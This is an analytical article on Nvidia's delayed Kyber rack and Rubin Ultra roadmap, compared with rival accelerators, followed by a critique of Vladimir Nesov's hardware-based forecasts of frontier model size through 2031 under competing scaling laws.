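In March 2025 Nvidia started counting dies instead of packages in its product names. It called the 2026 rack Vera Rubin NVL144, because each of the 72 GPUs has two compute dies. The 2027 rack was Rubin Ultra NVL576, and heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains that this meant 144 GPUs with four compute dies each. Nvidia later went back to counting packages and renamed the 2026 rack NVL72. It added a note about the "branding change" to an October 2025 blog post, but the post still describes the 2027 rack as connecting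 576 GPUs.

That rack, called Kyber, replaces horizontal trays with upright blades. GPU and CPU blades at the front and switch blades at the back plug into a large circuit board between them, called a midplane. Each Rubin Ultra GPU would have 1 TB of memory in 16 stacks of HBM4E, a faster version of Rubin's memory. Data Center Dynamics gives the rack's memory bandwidth as 4.6 petabytes per second, or 32 TB/s per GPU. Each GPU would have 3.5 times Rubin's memory capacity but only 1.7 times its bandwidth, so reading all of the memory once would take 31 milliseconds instead of 15.

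In March 2026 Nvidia expanded its 2027 plan from one Rubin Ultra machine to three: one in the existing 72-GPU rack, one in a 144-GPU Kyber rack, and a new NVL576 that connects eight of the 72-GPU racks by optical links. The number in the NVL576 name now counts GPU packages, so the new machine has four times as many packages as the one announced under that name a year earlier.

The bandwidth between GPUs seems to have shrunk over the same year. The 2025 plan gave the Kyber rack 1.5 petabytes per second, or about 10 TB/s per GPU. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) analyzed the March announcements for SemiAnalysis in *Nvidia*. They report 14.4 terabits per second per GPU in each direction, or 3.6 TB/s in total, which is no more than Nvidia first announced for Rubin. Their details came from prototypes that Nvidia meant to redesign, so the final figure may be higher.

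### The reported delay

On July 6, 2026, SemiAnalysis published a series of posts that contradicted much of this plan. 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a Chinese news report, summarizes them:

- Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028, because the midplane was too hard to manufacture.
- Nvidia had dropped a stopgap that placed two of the existing racks back to back and joined them with copper. Cloud companies objected to its odd design and the work of maintaining it.
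- The optically linked NVL576 would probably be late as well, or ship only in small numbers.
- Nvidia had canceled the four-die Rubin Ultra, leaving a two-die version with about half the performance.

The last change matters most for the chip. Nvidia had advertised 100 petaFLOP/s of FP4 for the four-die GPU, twice the 50 it advertises for Rubin. If SemiAnalysis is right, Rubin Ultra will be a memory upgrade, much like the GB300.

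The table gives counts in packages for every version. The last row is based on the assumption that the two-die GPU has half the memory of the four-die one, which SemiAnalysis didn't specify.

| Version | Date of plan | GPUs per domain | Compute dies | HBM per GPU | HBM per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL144, now NVL72 | March 2025 | 72 | 144 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576, one Kyber rack | March 2025 | 144 | 576 | 1 TB | 144 TB |
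| Rubin Ultra NVL72, existing rack | March 2026 | 72 | 288 | 1 TB | 72 TB |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144, one Kyber rack | March 2026 | 144 | 576 | 1 TB | 144 TB |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576, eight existing racks | March 2026 | 576 | 2,304 | 1 TB | 576 TB |
| Rubin Ultra NVL72 with two dies per GPU | SemiAnalysis, July 2026 | 72 | 144 | about 0.5 TB | about 36 TB |

On this account, the largest domain that customers can buy in quantity in 2027 will have about a quarter of the memory that Nvidia promised in 2025. Forecasts that matched future models to the 144 TB rack would have to change.

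Nvidia said its roadmap was intact after a report that its Kyber rack had been delayed to 2028. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, covered the report on the day it appeared, and four days later Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, wrote that Nvidia had denied the delay. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin in mid-July but didn't address the Kyber rack. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'nın çeyrek gelirinde rekor* reports that Huang also denied any delay to the Rubin Ultra GPU.

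In November Kress, by then also interim chief executive, repeated in NVIDIA's results that "our roadmap is on track". Kerravala's summary of the earnings call puts the arrival of Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, but doesn't mention Kyber.

Most of these statements are compatible with the SemiAnalysis report. Nvidia could ship a two-die Rubin Ultra in the existing rack in 2027 and truthfully say the GPU was on time. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) quotes supplier sources in Taiwan who similarly separated the two, expecting the rack's problems to leave the chip roadmap unchanged. Nvidia's general denial covers the rack, so the delay remains unconfirmed, but the company could have settled the matter by giving a date for Kyber or the number of dies in Rubin Ultra.

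When Nvidia displayed a Rubin Ultra tray in March, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* noted that the GPU package looked small and speculated that Nvidia had stacked the dies. A package with only two compute dies would also look small, so the display was a slight hint of that design.

### Wires and switch ports

Nvidia has nearly run out of ways to make a copper-linked domain larger. In the GB200 rack, 72 pairs of wires connect each GPU to the switches, with half the pairs carrying data in each direction. Rubin sends data both ways over every pair at once, which doubled the bandwidth with roughly the same 5,000 cables. Doubling it again on the same wires would require doubling the signal speed, which Patel and colleagues report Nvidia hasn't managed to do.

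*Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026) calculates that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 4.7-fold every two years over a decade, while the bandwidth of the links between them grew only 1.9-fold. Madhavan's employer, Lightmatter, sells optical links, and the arithmetic figure includes gains from the move to lower precision. Still, both rates are close to those calculated earlier for the A100 and Rubin.

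Switch ports also limit how many GPUs can be directly connected. Patel and colleagues describe a Kyber rack with 72 switch chips, each with 144 ports. Each GPU connects one of its 72 pairs to each switch, so all 144 GPUs can reach each other through a single switch, and every port is used. Suppliers have also explored a 288-GPU system made of two adjacent Kyber racks, which would need switches with twice as many ports to give every GPU the same direct access. Patel and colleagues estimate that this would require up to 20,736 additional pairs of wires.

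### The midplane

Connecting 144 GPUs takes 144 × 72, or 10,368 pairs of wires. 龙 cites an estimate of more than 20,000 cables, which would make the rack over 30% heavier. Either way, the cabling would be unwieldy, so Nvidia moved the connections into the midplane. The midplane also shortens assembly, since each blade plugs into it.

The difficulty is making the board. According to 龙, it has 78 layers, made by pressing together three 26-layer boards. The copper lines are at most 25 micrometers wide, about a third the width of a human hair, and must carry very fast signals without distorting them. Small defects add up over so many layers. If a factory got each layer right 99% of the time (a figure chosen only for illustration), fewer than half of its finished boards would work.

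A board this dense is also risky to use. Lockwood examined the 2025 prototype and calculated that its four midplanes had more than 87,000 pins in all. Each blade has to slide onto hundreds of them without bending any. The 2026 version has two midplanes and half as many blades, each with four GPUs instead of two. A damaged pin would still be harder to repair than a faulty cable, because each midplane serves half the rack.

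### Optical links

Copper reaches about 1 meter at these speeds and optical fiber about 1 kilometer, according to Madhavan, so a domain of eight racks needs fiber between the racks. SemiAnalysis had analyzed a 576-GPU version of the GB200 with ordinary plug-in transceivers and found that they made the system far too expensive. Nvidia built an internal prototype of this kind, called Polyphe.

The alternative is co-packaged optics, which puts the converter between electrical signals and light in the same package as the switch chip. This saves power because the electrical signal travels a much shorter distance. Nvidia already uses the technology in switches for its scale-out network. Patel and colleagues expected it to appear only in test quantities in Rubin Ultra's scale-up links and to reach volume production with Feynman. They therefore had doubts about the NVL576 even before July.

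Optical links work over longer distances but add some delay. In the NVL576, data for a GPU in another rack presumably passes through three switches, one in each rack and one between them, while data sent within a rack passes through only one. For a model with as many exchanges per token as Kimi K3, keeping each layer's experts within one rack may still be faster.

### Memory, power and cooling

A Kyber rack with four-die GPUs would need 2,304 stacks of HBM, four times as many as a Rubin rack. The 576,000 stacks that now go into Rubin each month are enough for 1,000 Rubin racks but would fill only 250 of these Kyber racks. Each stack would also hold about 64 GB, up from 36. Makers reach such capacities with denser memory dies and taller stacks, and taller stacks are harder to build and cool. HBM is already scarce and expensive, which would be a plausible reason to cancel the four-die GPU,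 though 龙's account of the posts gives no reason.

Customers must rebuild more than the rack to meet its power needs. Today's racks distribute electricity at 54 volts. At that voltage, a 600-kilowatt rack would need about 11,000 amperes, but the liquid-cooled copper bars in Nvidia's present design carry at most 5,000, enough for 270 kilowatts. At 800 volts, the same rack would need only 750 amperes. StorageReview's *NVIDIA offers a preview of what's next for gigawatt scale AI factories* describes the plan to move to 800-volt direct current for this reason.

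The conversion equipment has its own rack beside each Kyber rack. The power rack Lockwood saw had seven 110-kilowatt power supplies, so it could deliver 660 kilowatts with one in reserve. It also had batteries, mainly to protect the grid connection from sudden swings in power draw when all the GPUs start or stop computing together.

Lockwood wondered whether the 2026 design might need only 300 kilowatts, because it has half as many blades. It still has 144 GPUs, though, so it should need about the same power if each GPU has four dies. If each has two, 300 kilowatts is plausible. A company that had prepared 600 kilowatts for each rack would then have twice the power it needs, and could use the rest for other racks only if floor space and cooling allowed it.

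Customers who don't want to rebuild can stay with the existing rack. Huang said in March that Nvidia would keep offering it for new generations, and SemiAnalysis expects sales of that rack to make up for the missing Kyber sales. That limits the financial damage of a delay, but it also keeps domains at 72 GPUs for longer.

### Feynman

Feynman, due in 2028, combines several changes, each difficult on its own. Patel and colleagues list a new manufacturing process (TSMC's A16), dies bonded directly on top of each other, custom HBM and co-packaged optics. Huang also announced a new CPU called Rosa and a new version of the Groq chip, the LP40. SemiAnalysis expects the LP40 to use Nvidia's own links, so GPUs and Groq chips can exchange data directly instead of over Ethernet. Groq had planned to stack ordinary memory on top of this chip to supplement its small SRAM.

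The largest Feynman system, the NVL1152, joins eight Kyber racks into a domain of 1,152 GPUs. Nvidia gave no memory capacity for the Feynman GPU in its March announcements. If each GPU had 1 TB, like the original Rubin Ultra, the domain would have 1,152 TB. Eight racks at 600 kilowatts each would draw 4.8 megawatts.

Nvidia has described the wiring inconsistently. Its technical post describes optical links between racks, while Huang told financial analysts that the system would be "all CPO", meaning co-packaged optics throughout. Patel and colleagues expect copper within each rack, because optics at every GPU would still be too costly and unreliable, and they think the plan is very likely to change.

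Feynman's largest system depends on the Kyber rack, which is reportedly late. A delay of more than 12 months from the second half of 2027 would move Kyber to late 2028, about when Feynman is due. Nvidia would then have to introduce a new rack, a new GPU and a new kind of link at nearly the same time, unless it ships Feynman in the 72-GPU rack first.

### AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei

SemiAnalysis argued in July that Nvidia had no proven way to enlarge Rubin Ultra's domain beyond 72 GPUs, and that AMD's MI500X or Google's TPU 8i could therefore overtake it. AMD said in January 2026 that it would launch the MI500 series in 2027 with HBM4E. An earlier SemiAnalysis report described a system with 256 of these GPUs in two racks, plus a third rack of switches. If each GPU has at least as much memory as the MI455X (432 GB), the system would have 111 TB or more, about three times as much as 72 two-die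 Rubin Ultras. But AMD would face the same problem of carrying fast signals between racks, and it did not plan to deliver its first 72-GPU racks until late 2026.

Google's TPU 8i, with 295 TB of HBM per pod, still wasn't on general sale in November 2026, so it will probably compete with Rubin Ultra for most of its life. Amazon plans to connect 1,152 Trainium4 chips in one domain in 2027, a year before Nvidia's domain of the same size. In December 2025, Amazon said Trainium4 would have twice the memory of Trainium3, which would be 288 GB per chip and about 330 TB per domain.

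Huawei has announced the largest machine. Its Atlas 960 SuperPoD, planned for the fourth quarter of 2027, would link 15,488 chips with 288 GB of memory each, or almost 4.5 PB in total. It would fill 220 cabinets, so most of its links have to be optical. The CloudMatrix gave Huawei experience that Nvidia lacks with optical scale-up links. The Atlas 950, due in late 2026, will be a better test of whether Huawei can use them to connect thousands of chips.

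### How well Nvidia has kept its dates

| Machine | Nvidia's plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| H100 domain of 256 GPUs | Announced in 2022 | Never shipped |
| GB200 NVL72 | Announced in March 2024 for late 2024 | First racks in 2024, few in service by February 2025 |
| GB200 domain of 576 GPUs | Announced in March 2024 | Internal prototype |
| GB300 NVL72 | Announced in March 2025 for the second half of 2025 | Shipped in 2025 |
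| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Announced in March 2025 for the second half of 2026 | Shipments from August 2026 |
| Rubin CPX | Announced in September 2025 for late 2026 | Missing from the platform by March 2026 |
| Kyber rack | Announced in March 2025 for the second half of 2027 | 2028, according to SemiAnalysis; Nvidia denies a delay |

GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap* records Nvidia's 2025 promises for the GB300 and Vera Rubin. Nvidia met both, though Rubin's bandwidth was somewhat lower than announced.

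Nvidia's record is much worse for domains of more than 72 GPUs. It has announced one with every major architecture since Hopper but hasn't yet sold any in large numbers. The obstacle has usually been the cost or difficulty of the links rather than the GPU. This makes the report about Kyber easier to believe, since the midplane is also a problem with the links.

Customers can also have to wait well after a new rack first ships before they can use it fully, as happened with frontier-scale training on the GB200. Rubin kept the GB200's basic rack design, and the large cloud companies put it into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for Blackwell, according to Kerravala. Kyber changes the blades, wiring and power supply at once, so its rollout will probably be more like the GB200's. If the first Kyber racks ship in late 2028, labs may not train their largest models on them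 until 2029.

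## Forecasts of model size made from hardware roadmaps

In 2026 the forecaster Vladimir Nesov estimated how large the biggest AI models would be in each year up to 2031. The estimates rise from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028 and 1.4 quadrillion in 2031. For each year, Nesov estimated the largest model that the available machines could serve at a reasonable speed and the largest that the available compute could train, then took the smaller number.

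### How large a model the racks can serve

Nesov wants each user to get up to 80 tokens per second and assumes that drafting tokens ahead triples a model's speed. The model then has to make about 27 passes per second, so each pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. The calculation includes only the time spent reading memory, so actual speeds would be lower, perhaps 60 tokens per second.

A pipeline of racks holds the model. In every rack, FP4 weights fill half of the HBM and KV caches fill the other half. On each pass, a rack reads all of its weights but only some of its caches, because most requests are in other racks at that moment. In a pipeline of three racks, it reads a third of them. If T is the time a rack takes to read all its HBM once, then for N racks:

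time per pass = N × (T ÷ 2 + T ÷ 2N) = (N + 1) × T ÷ 2

This can be at most 37.5 milliseconds, so:

N ≤ 75 milliseconds ÷ T − 1

A GB200 rack reads its memory in 24 milliseconds, which gives 2.1, rounded down to two racks. For Rubin, Nesov uses 13 milliseconds, which gives 4.8, rounded down to four racks.

If weights fill half of the HBM and each weight takes half a byte, a system can hold one parameter for every byte of HBM. Two GB200 racks with 13.8 TB each can therefore serve a model with 27 trillion parameters, and four Rubin racks with 20.7 TB each can serve one with 83 trillion.

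| Machine | Year | Time to read all HBM | Domains in the pipeline | HBM per domain | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2023 | 20 ms | 2 | 0.64 TB | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 2024 | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 TB | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 24 ms | 2 | 14 TB | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 36 ms | 1 | 20 TB | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 13 ms | 4 | 20 TB | 83 trillion |
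| Rubin Ultra, Kyber rack | 2028 | 12–13 ms | 4 | 110 TB | 442 trillion |
| Feynman, eight Kyber racks, first version | 2029 | 16 ms | 3 | 590 TB | 1.7 quadrillion |
| Feynman, eight Kyber racks, second version | 2030 | 14 ms | 4 | 740 TB | 2.9 quadrillion |

(The years are when Nesov expects enough of each machine to be in use, about a year after its release.)

The Rubin figure has no margin. At the GPU's current bandwidth, the read time is 15 milliseconds, which allows exactly four racks. Any delay between the racks would reduce the number of racks to three and the limit to 62 trillion parameters.

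The GB300's limit is lower than the GB200's, although the GB300 has more memory and the same bandwidth. This is a side effect of always filling half the memory with KV caches, which take time to read. An operator could leave the extra memory empty and serve at least as large a model as on the GB200.

### How large a model the compute can train

Nesov assumes that a lab trains its largest model in FP8 for three months at 40% of peak speed. For 2026 models, the training system is 200,000 H100s or the equivalent, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. For 2028 models, it is 3 gigawatts of Blackwell GPUs, out of the 10 gigawatts that a leading lab might have by then, which gives 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Growth slows after that because labs can't keep raising their spending so quickly. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he had calculated that if costs kept growing at the recent rate, a training system would cost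 $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030.

The next step is the number of training tokens per active parameter. Meta's work on Llama 3 suggests about 40 for a dense model. Nesov triples this for a sparsity of 8 and multiplies it by six for a sparsity of 30, which gives 120 and 240. For 2026, at a sparsity of 8:

active parameters = √(1.3 × 10^27 ÷ (6 × 120)) = 1.3 trillion

The total is about 10 trillion, and the model needs 160 trillion training tokens.

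For 2028, Nesov assumes a sparsity of 30 because the Kyber racks would have plenty of room. The same formula gives 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens, which is 4.5 times the 200 trillion different tokens Nesov expects a lab to have. Nesov splits this factor equally between model size and repetition, making the model √4.5, or 2.1, times larger and training it for 2.1 epochs, or passes over the data. That leaves the compute unchanged and gives 7.9 trillion active and 240 trillion total parameters.

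| Year | Training compute | Sparsity | Epochs | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 8 | 1 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 8 | 1.3 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 30 | 2.1 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 30 | 2.9 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion |
| 2030 | 10^29 | 30 | 3.1 | 26 trillion | 790 trillion |
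| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 30 | 3.9 | 48 trillion | 1.4 quadrillion |

In every row, the model is smaller than the serving limit for its year, so from 2026 on the size depends mainly on training compute. The racks still affect it indirectly, because they determine what sparsity Nesov allows. Total size grows eightfold between 2027 and 2028, and the change in sparsity from 8 to 30 accounts for a factor of 3.75.

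The way Nesov handles the data shortage also makes models grow faster. Once a lab runs out of new text, the steps above combine to:

active parameters = (compute ÷ 6)^0.75 ÷ (tokens per parameter^0.25 × unique tokens^0.5)

When data is limited, model size grows as compute to the power 0.75, compared with 0.5 when data is plentiful. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar exponent, 0.73, in 2020, but the later Chinchilla law has a lower one.

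### The 2026 prediction with less compute

For 2024, when H100 servers were the standard machine, Nesov's method gives a model with 4.2 trillion total parameters, but a pipeline of two servers could serve only 1.3 trillion. Nesov concludes that hardware limited model size more in 2024 than in any other year. Yet Erdil estimates that the leading models had only 200 to 400 billion parameters, far below even the serving limit. Labs evidently had other reasons to keep them small, such as cost.

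The main problem with Nesov's 2026 forecast is its compute figure. Nesov assumed 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, but Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26. Putting 10^26 into the same formula gives 370 billion active parameters and about 3 trillion in total.

| Training compute | Total parameters at a sparsity of 8 | Total parameters at a sparsity of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP (Nesov) | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
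| 5 × 10^26 | 6.7 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 10^26 (Anthropic's limit) | 3.0 trillion | 7.9 trillion |

The middle row uses Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run in September 2025 according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025).

The 3-trillion-parameter model is close in size to Kimi K3, though K3 has less than a third as many active parameters. Two GB200 racks can serve a model nine times as large as the 3-trillion-parameter one, so they wouldn't have limited its size.

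This recalculation applies to a typical Claude model rather than the largest one. Nesov thought Mythos 5 was probably the model trained with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and Anthropic's statement is consistent with that. The prediction of 10 trillion parameters could therefore be right for Mythos but much too high for most models people used in 2026.

Nesov's estimate of the labs' hardware looks better. It gives each leading lab 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026, excluding the capacity that cloud companies use to sell the lab's models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for Anthropic and OpenAI, which may include that capacity. The assumption that a lab would use 300 megawatts for a single training run is more doubtful. At the same efficiency, 10^26 FLOP takes about 23 megawatts for three months.

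### The 2028 prediction without Kyber

The 240-trillion-parameter model of 2028 needs Kyber racks with four-die Rubin Ultra GPUs, which won't be there in time if SemiAnalysis is right.

If labs instead have two-die GPUs in the existing 72-GPU rack, each GPU would have 384 GB of memory, half of what Nesov assumed for the four-die version. A rack would then have 27.6 TB, and a pipeline of four racks could serve about 110 trillion parameters, less than half of what the 2028 model needs.

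Even a limit of 110 trillion parameters depends on memory faster than Rubin's. To read 384 GB in 15 milliseconds, the GPU needs 3.2 TB/s from each of its eight memory stacks, and Rubin's stacks deliver 2.4 TB/s. Nesov expects 3.6 to 4.0 TB/s from the next generation. If the stacks delivered only 2.6 to 3.1 TB/s, a pipeline could have only three racks, and the limit would be 83 trillion parameters.

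A lab in this position could still use all of its training compute by making the model less sparse. At a sparsity of 8, Nesov's method gives 9.4 trillion active parameters and 75 trillion total parameters, which fits. By Nesov's estimate, going from a sparsity of 30 to 8 is like losing half the training compute. The loss may be smaller when data is scarce, since sparser models need more data. So without Kyber, the largest model of 2028 would have about a third as many total parameters as Nesov predicted, but its quality would fall by a much smaller proportion.

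If Nesov's compute figure for 2028 is also 13 times too high, the racks no longer limit model size. The method then gives a model of about 35 trillion parameters at a sparsity of 30, which two ordinary Rubin racks could serve.

### Nesov's earlier view of Nvidia's racks

In late 2025, Nesov expected that Nvidia's GPUs would not be able to serve a model with 30 trillion total parameters efficiently until about 2029, or perhaps late 2028. The 2026 forecast is that they will serve models of up to 83 trillion parameters in 2027.

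Nesov earlier compared the memory of single scale-up domains. A GB300 rack has 20 TB, which seemed too little for tens of trillions of parameters plus KV caches. Nvidia planned its next big step, the Kyber rack, for 2027, and Nesov added a year or two for companies to install enough of them. Google's Ironwood TPUs had at least 50 TB per domain and were arriving in large numbers in 2026. Nesov therefore thought Google and Anthropic might have flagship models with tens of trillions of parameters by the end of 2026, while OpenAI would fall behind unless it got TPUs or something similar.

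The 2026 method uses a time limit instead of comparing memory sizes. Nesov had already accepted that a model could use a few domains, but had not calculated how many. The new calculation shows that fast memory makes longer pipelines practical, so it allows four racks for Rubin and one for the GB300. The earlier date was pessimistic even under the earlier method's assumptions, because at 4 bits per weight, 30 trillion parameters and an equal amount of KV cache take 30 TB, or two Rubin racks.

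In April 2025, Nesov thought the 72-GPU Blackwell rack was roughly sufficient for the largest models that a $30 billion Blackwell training system could train compute-optimally. That view is closer to the 2026 forecast than to the one in between. The hardware plans stayed largely the same, so most of the change in the forecasts came from how Nesov converted memory into model size.

It isn't publicly known whether any flagship model has reached tens of trillions of parameters. Based on the table above, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is unlikely to have done so.

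### Experts spread over several racks

Nesov's late-2025 argument depends on each layer's experts staying within one scale-up domain. A commenter pointed out that DeepSeek had already spread V3's experts over 40 servers, which together have 25.6 TB of memory. If labs can do this with larger models, neither the memory of a single domain nor the length of a pipeline limits model size.

DeepSeek's figures support the commenter for models of moderate size. V3 spent about 15 milliseconds per pass exchanging data between servers, well within the 37.5 milliseconds Nesov allows. Kimi K3 has more layers but sends slightly less data in each, so the same calculation gives roughly 20 milliseconds, excluding the fixed delay of each exchange. Hopper servers could therefore have served a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at Nesov's target speed, although the pipeline rule puts their limit at 1.3 trillion.

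For a 240-trillion-parameter model, the objection is weaker. Nesov replied that every layer incurs the slower network's delay twice and that DeepSeek's design probably can't be extended to the largest models. The amount of data is also a problem. If vector length grows with the square root of active parameters, the 2028 model's vectors would be about 15 times as long as V3's, but Rubin's connection to other racks is only about 4.5 times as fast as DeepSeek's network. With the same number of layers, experts and tokens per GPU, the exchanges would take nearly 50 milliseconds, which is too slow.

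Nesov also said the forecast is meant more as a minimum than a maximum. Extra total parameters add little to the cost of a token, so a lab has little reason to stay far below the size its racks can serve. The cost estimates for DeepSeek-V3 support this for long contexts. But the open models of 2026 are all far below the limit, which Nesov attributes to Chinese labs having too little training compute and designing their models for eight-GPU servers.

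### Disputed scaling laws

Another commenter objected to extrapolating from Chinchilla, which was fitted to much smaller training runs. *Predictable Scale* (2025) proposes a scaling law called Farseer and reports that it extrapolates much better. In Chinchilla-style scaling, the best number of tokens per parameter stays roughly constant as compute grows. Under Farseer it keeps rising, so the best model for a given amount of compute is smaller than Nesov predicts.

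Nesov answered that Farseer's experiments reached only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and preferred to take the ratio from whatever experiments exist and assume that it stays about the same. The commenter then examined Farseer's published data and found that Chinchilla's law was systematically off at both ends of the range, but wasn't sure that Farseer, with nine adjustable numbers to Chinchilla's five, was the right replacement.

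The dispute over the ratio affects the forecast less than the compute figure does. If the right ratio were twice what Nesov assumes, the 2026 model would have about 7.5 trillion parameters instead of 10 trillion. In the 2028 forecast, data is already scarce, so doubling the ratio lowers the predicted size only from 240 trillion parameters to about 200 trillion.

### The returns to sparsity

Nesov's sparsity figures apparently come from *Parameters vs FLOPs* by Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025). They trained mixture-of-experts models in which between 0 and 98% of the experts were inactive for each token. For a fixed amount of training compute, the sparser models always had lower loss. The best sparse models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so they could train on more tokens with the same compute.

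Abnar and colleagues' largest training budget was 10^21 FLOP, about a millionth of what Nesov assumes for 2026. Their finding that ever greater sparsity helps holds only if total size is unlimited. When they fixed the total number of parameters, there was a best level of sparsity, and it fell as training compute rose, so a lab whose racks limit total size should make its models less sparse as it gets more compute. Sparse models also did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same pretraining loss, perhaps because they do less computation per token.

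Training hardware also limits sparsity, the ratio of total to active parameters. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, confirmed that no sparsity is optimal when only the number of FLOPs is fixed. Loss kept falling up to a sparsity of 67, the highest they tested. But very sparse models use GPUs poorly, because the experts are small and the GPUs spend more time exchanging data. In five days on 32 B200 GPUs, models with a sparsity above 25 couldn't complete the planned 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, about a tenth of what those GPUs could do at peak BF16 throughput.

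Sarkar and colleagues then gave each model only as many tokens as it could process in the five days. With that change, the best model was less sparse than the maximum. They tested the method's rankings in training runs of models with up to 250 billion total parameters. The best sparsity depends on the cluster, so their figures don't apply to a gigawatt data center. But the results show that a lab can't choose a sparsity of 30 just because its serving racks have room.

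### Training on repeated data

Nesov's equal division of the data shortage is a loose reading of a paper from May 2026, probably Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They add a penalty to the Chinchilla law for training on the same text repeatedly. In its simplest form:

penalty = constant × extra epochs × parameters ÷ unique tokens

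A larger model memorizes a small dataset more easily, so the penalty grows with model size as well as with repetition. In the most detailed version, each extra epoch does more harm than the one before. The law therefore recommends larger models and fewer epochs than Chinchilla does. Lovelace and colleagues trained the models that each law recommended for three budgets, and the ones their own law recommended performed best at all three.

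Their results can be used to check Nesov's rule. The Chinchilla recommendation gives the number of epochs the shortage would require at the original model size, and the rule divides that number equally.

| Unique tokens | Compute | Chinchilla | Nesov's rule | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 FLOP | 280 million parameters, 12 epochs | 970 million, 3.5 epochs | 700 million, 5 epochs |
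| 500 million | 10^19 | 390 million, 8 epochs | 1.1 billion, 2.8 epochs | 700 million, 5 epochs |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 700 million, 10 epochs | 2.2 billion, 3.2 epochs | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs |

The rule matches the third case almost exactly but gives too large a model in the other two. Lovelace and colleagues also found that much stronger weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small during training, cuts the penalty by about 70%. A lab that uses it can repeat its data more often and has less reason to enlarge the model.

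Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, reach a different conclusion. They compared repeated training with training on new text for models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A second epoch was worth nearly as much as new data. With a fixed amount of text, the best plan kept the number of training tokens per parameter slightly below its usual value, so extra compute went about equally to model size and epochs. After a certain number of epochs, the loss stopped improving. That point was close to where a repeated token is worth half a new one on average:

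epochs ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

If this holds for Nesov's models, they should be much smaller. The 2028 model would keep its original 3.7 trillion active parameters and train for 4.5 epochs. At a sparsity of 30, it would have 112 trillion total parameters, about as many as four racks of two-die Rubin Ultras could serve. The 2031 model would have about 370 trillion parameters instead of 1.4 quadrillion, but it would need 15 epochs, and the formula gives a useful maximum of about ten epochs at 240 tokens per parameter. With 200 trillion unique tokens, the largest useful model would have roughly 250 trillion parameters, and more compute wouldn't help without more data.

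*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a best model size that levels off as compute grows, and concludes that training on a fixed dataset with more compute eventually works better with a smaller model.

All of these laws come from small models, and Chai and Xiong used only dense ones. It isn't clear whether the harm from repetition in a mixture of experts depends on active or total parameters. If it depends on the total, repeated data would harm a model with a sparsity of 30 far more than these calculations suggest. Nesov accepts that sparsity helps less when data is scarce.

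The 200 trillion tokens are also a guess. One commenter thought labs might have much more, including images, video and code from their users. With twice as much unique data, Nesov's rule gives the 2028 model about 170 trillion parameters.

### The price of the 2028 model

Nesov projects that the 240-trillion-parameter model would cost $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens. The calculation starts from Mythos 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens, and assumes that it has 1.3 trillion active parameters. The cost of reading input depends mainly on active parameters, and the 2028 model has six times as many. Rubin's FP4 arithmetic is 1.8 times cheaper than the GB200's, so the input price is 3.3 times as high. Output costs five times as much as input, as is usual.

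The factor of 1.8 agrees with the ownership costs that Ibarra and colleagues calculated. The assumed size of Mythos is much less certain. If Mythos had only 370 billion active parameters, the same calculation would give a price of $118 per million input tokens for the 2028 model. But Nesov suspects that Anthropic's profit margin on Mythos is above 70%, which would allow lower prices.

At $165, output would cost slightly more than that of OpenAI's short-lived GPT-4.5. A lab could still find buyers if the model did much more valuable work.

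### Forecasts that start from total compute

Other forecasters have estimated training compute without considering what size of model a rack can serve. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether electric power, chip production, data, or the delays that add up as a model trains step by step would stop training compute from growing about fourfold a year. It found that power would probably run short first, followed by chips, and that delays would limit training only at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030.

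Nesov expects the 2031 model to use 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, Epoch AI's amount of compute would train a dense model with 41 trillion parameters. With Nesov's method, the same compute would train a sparse model with about 1.3 quadrillion.

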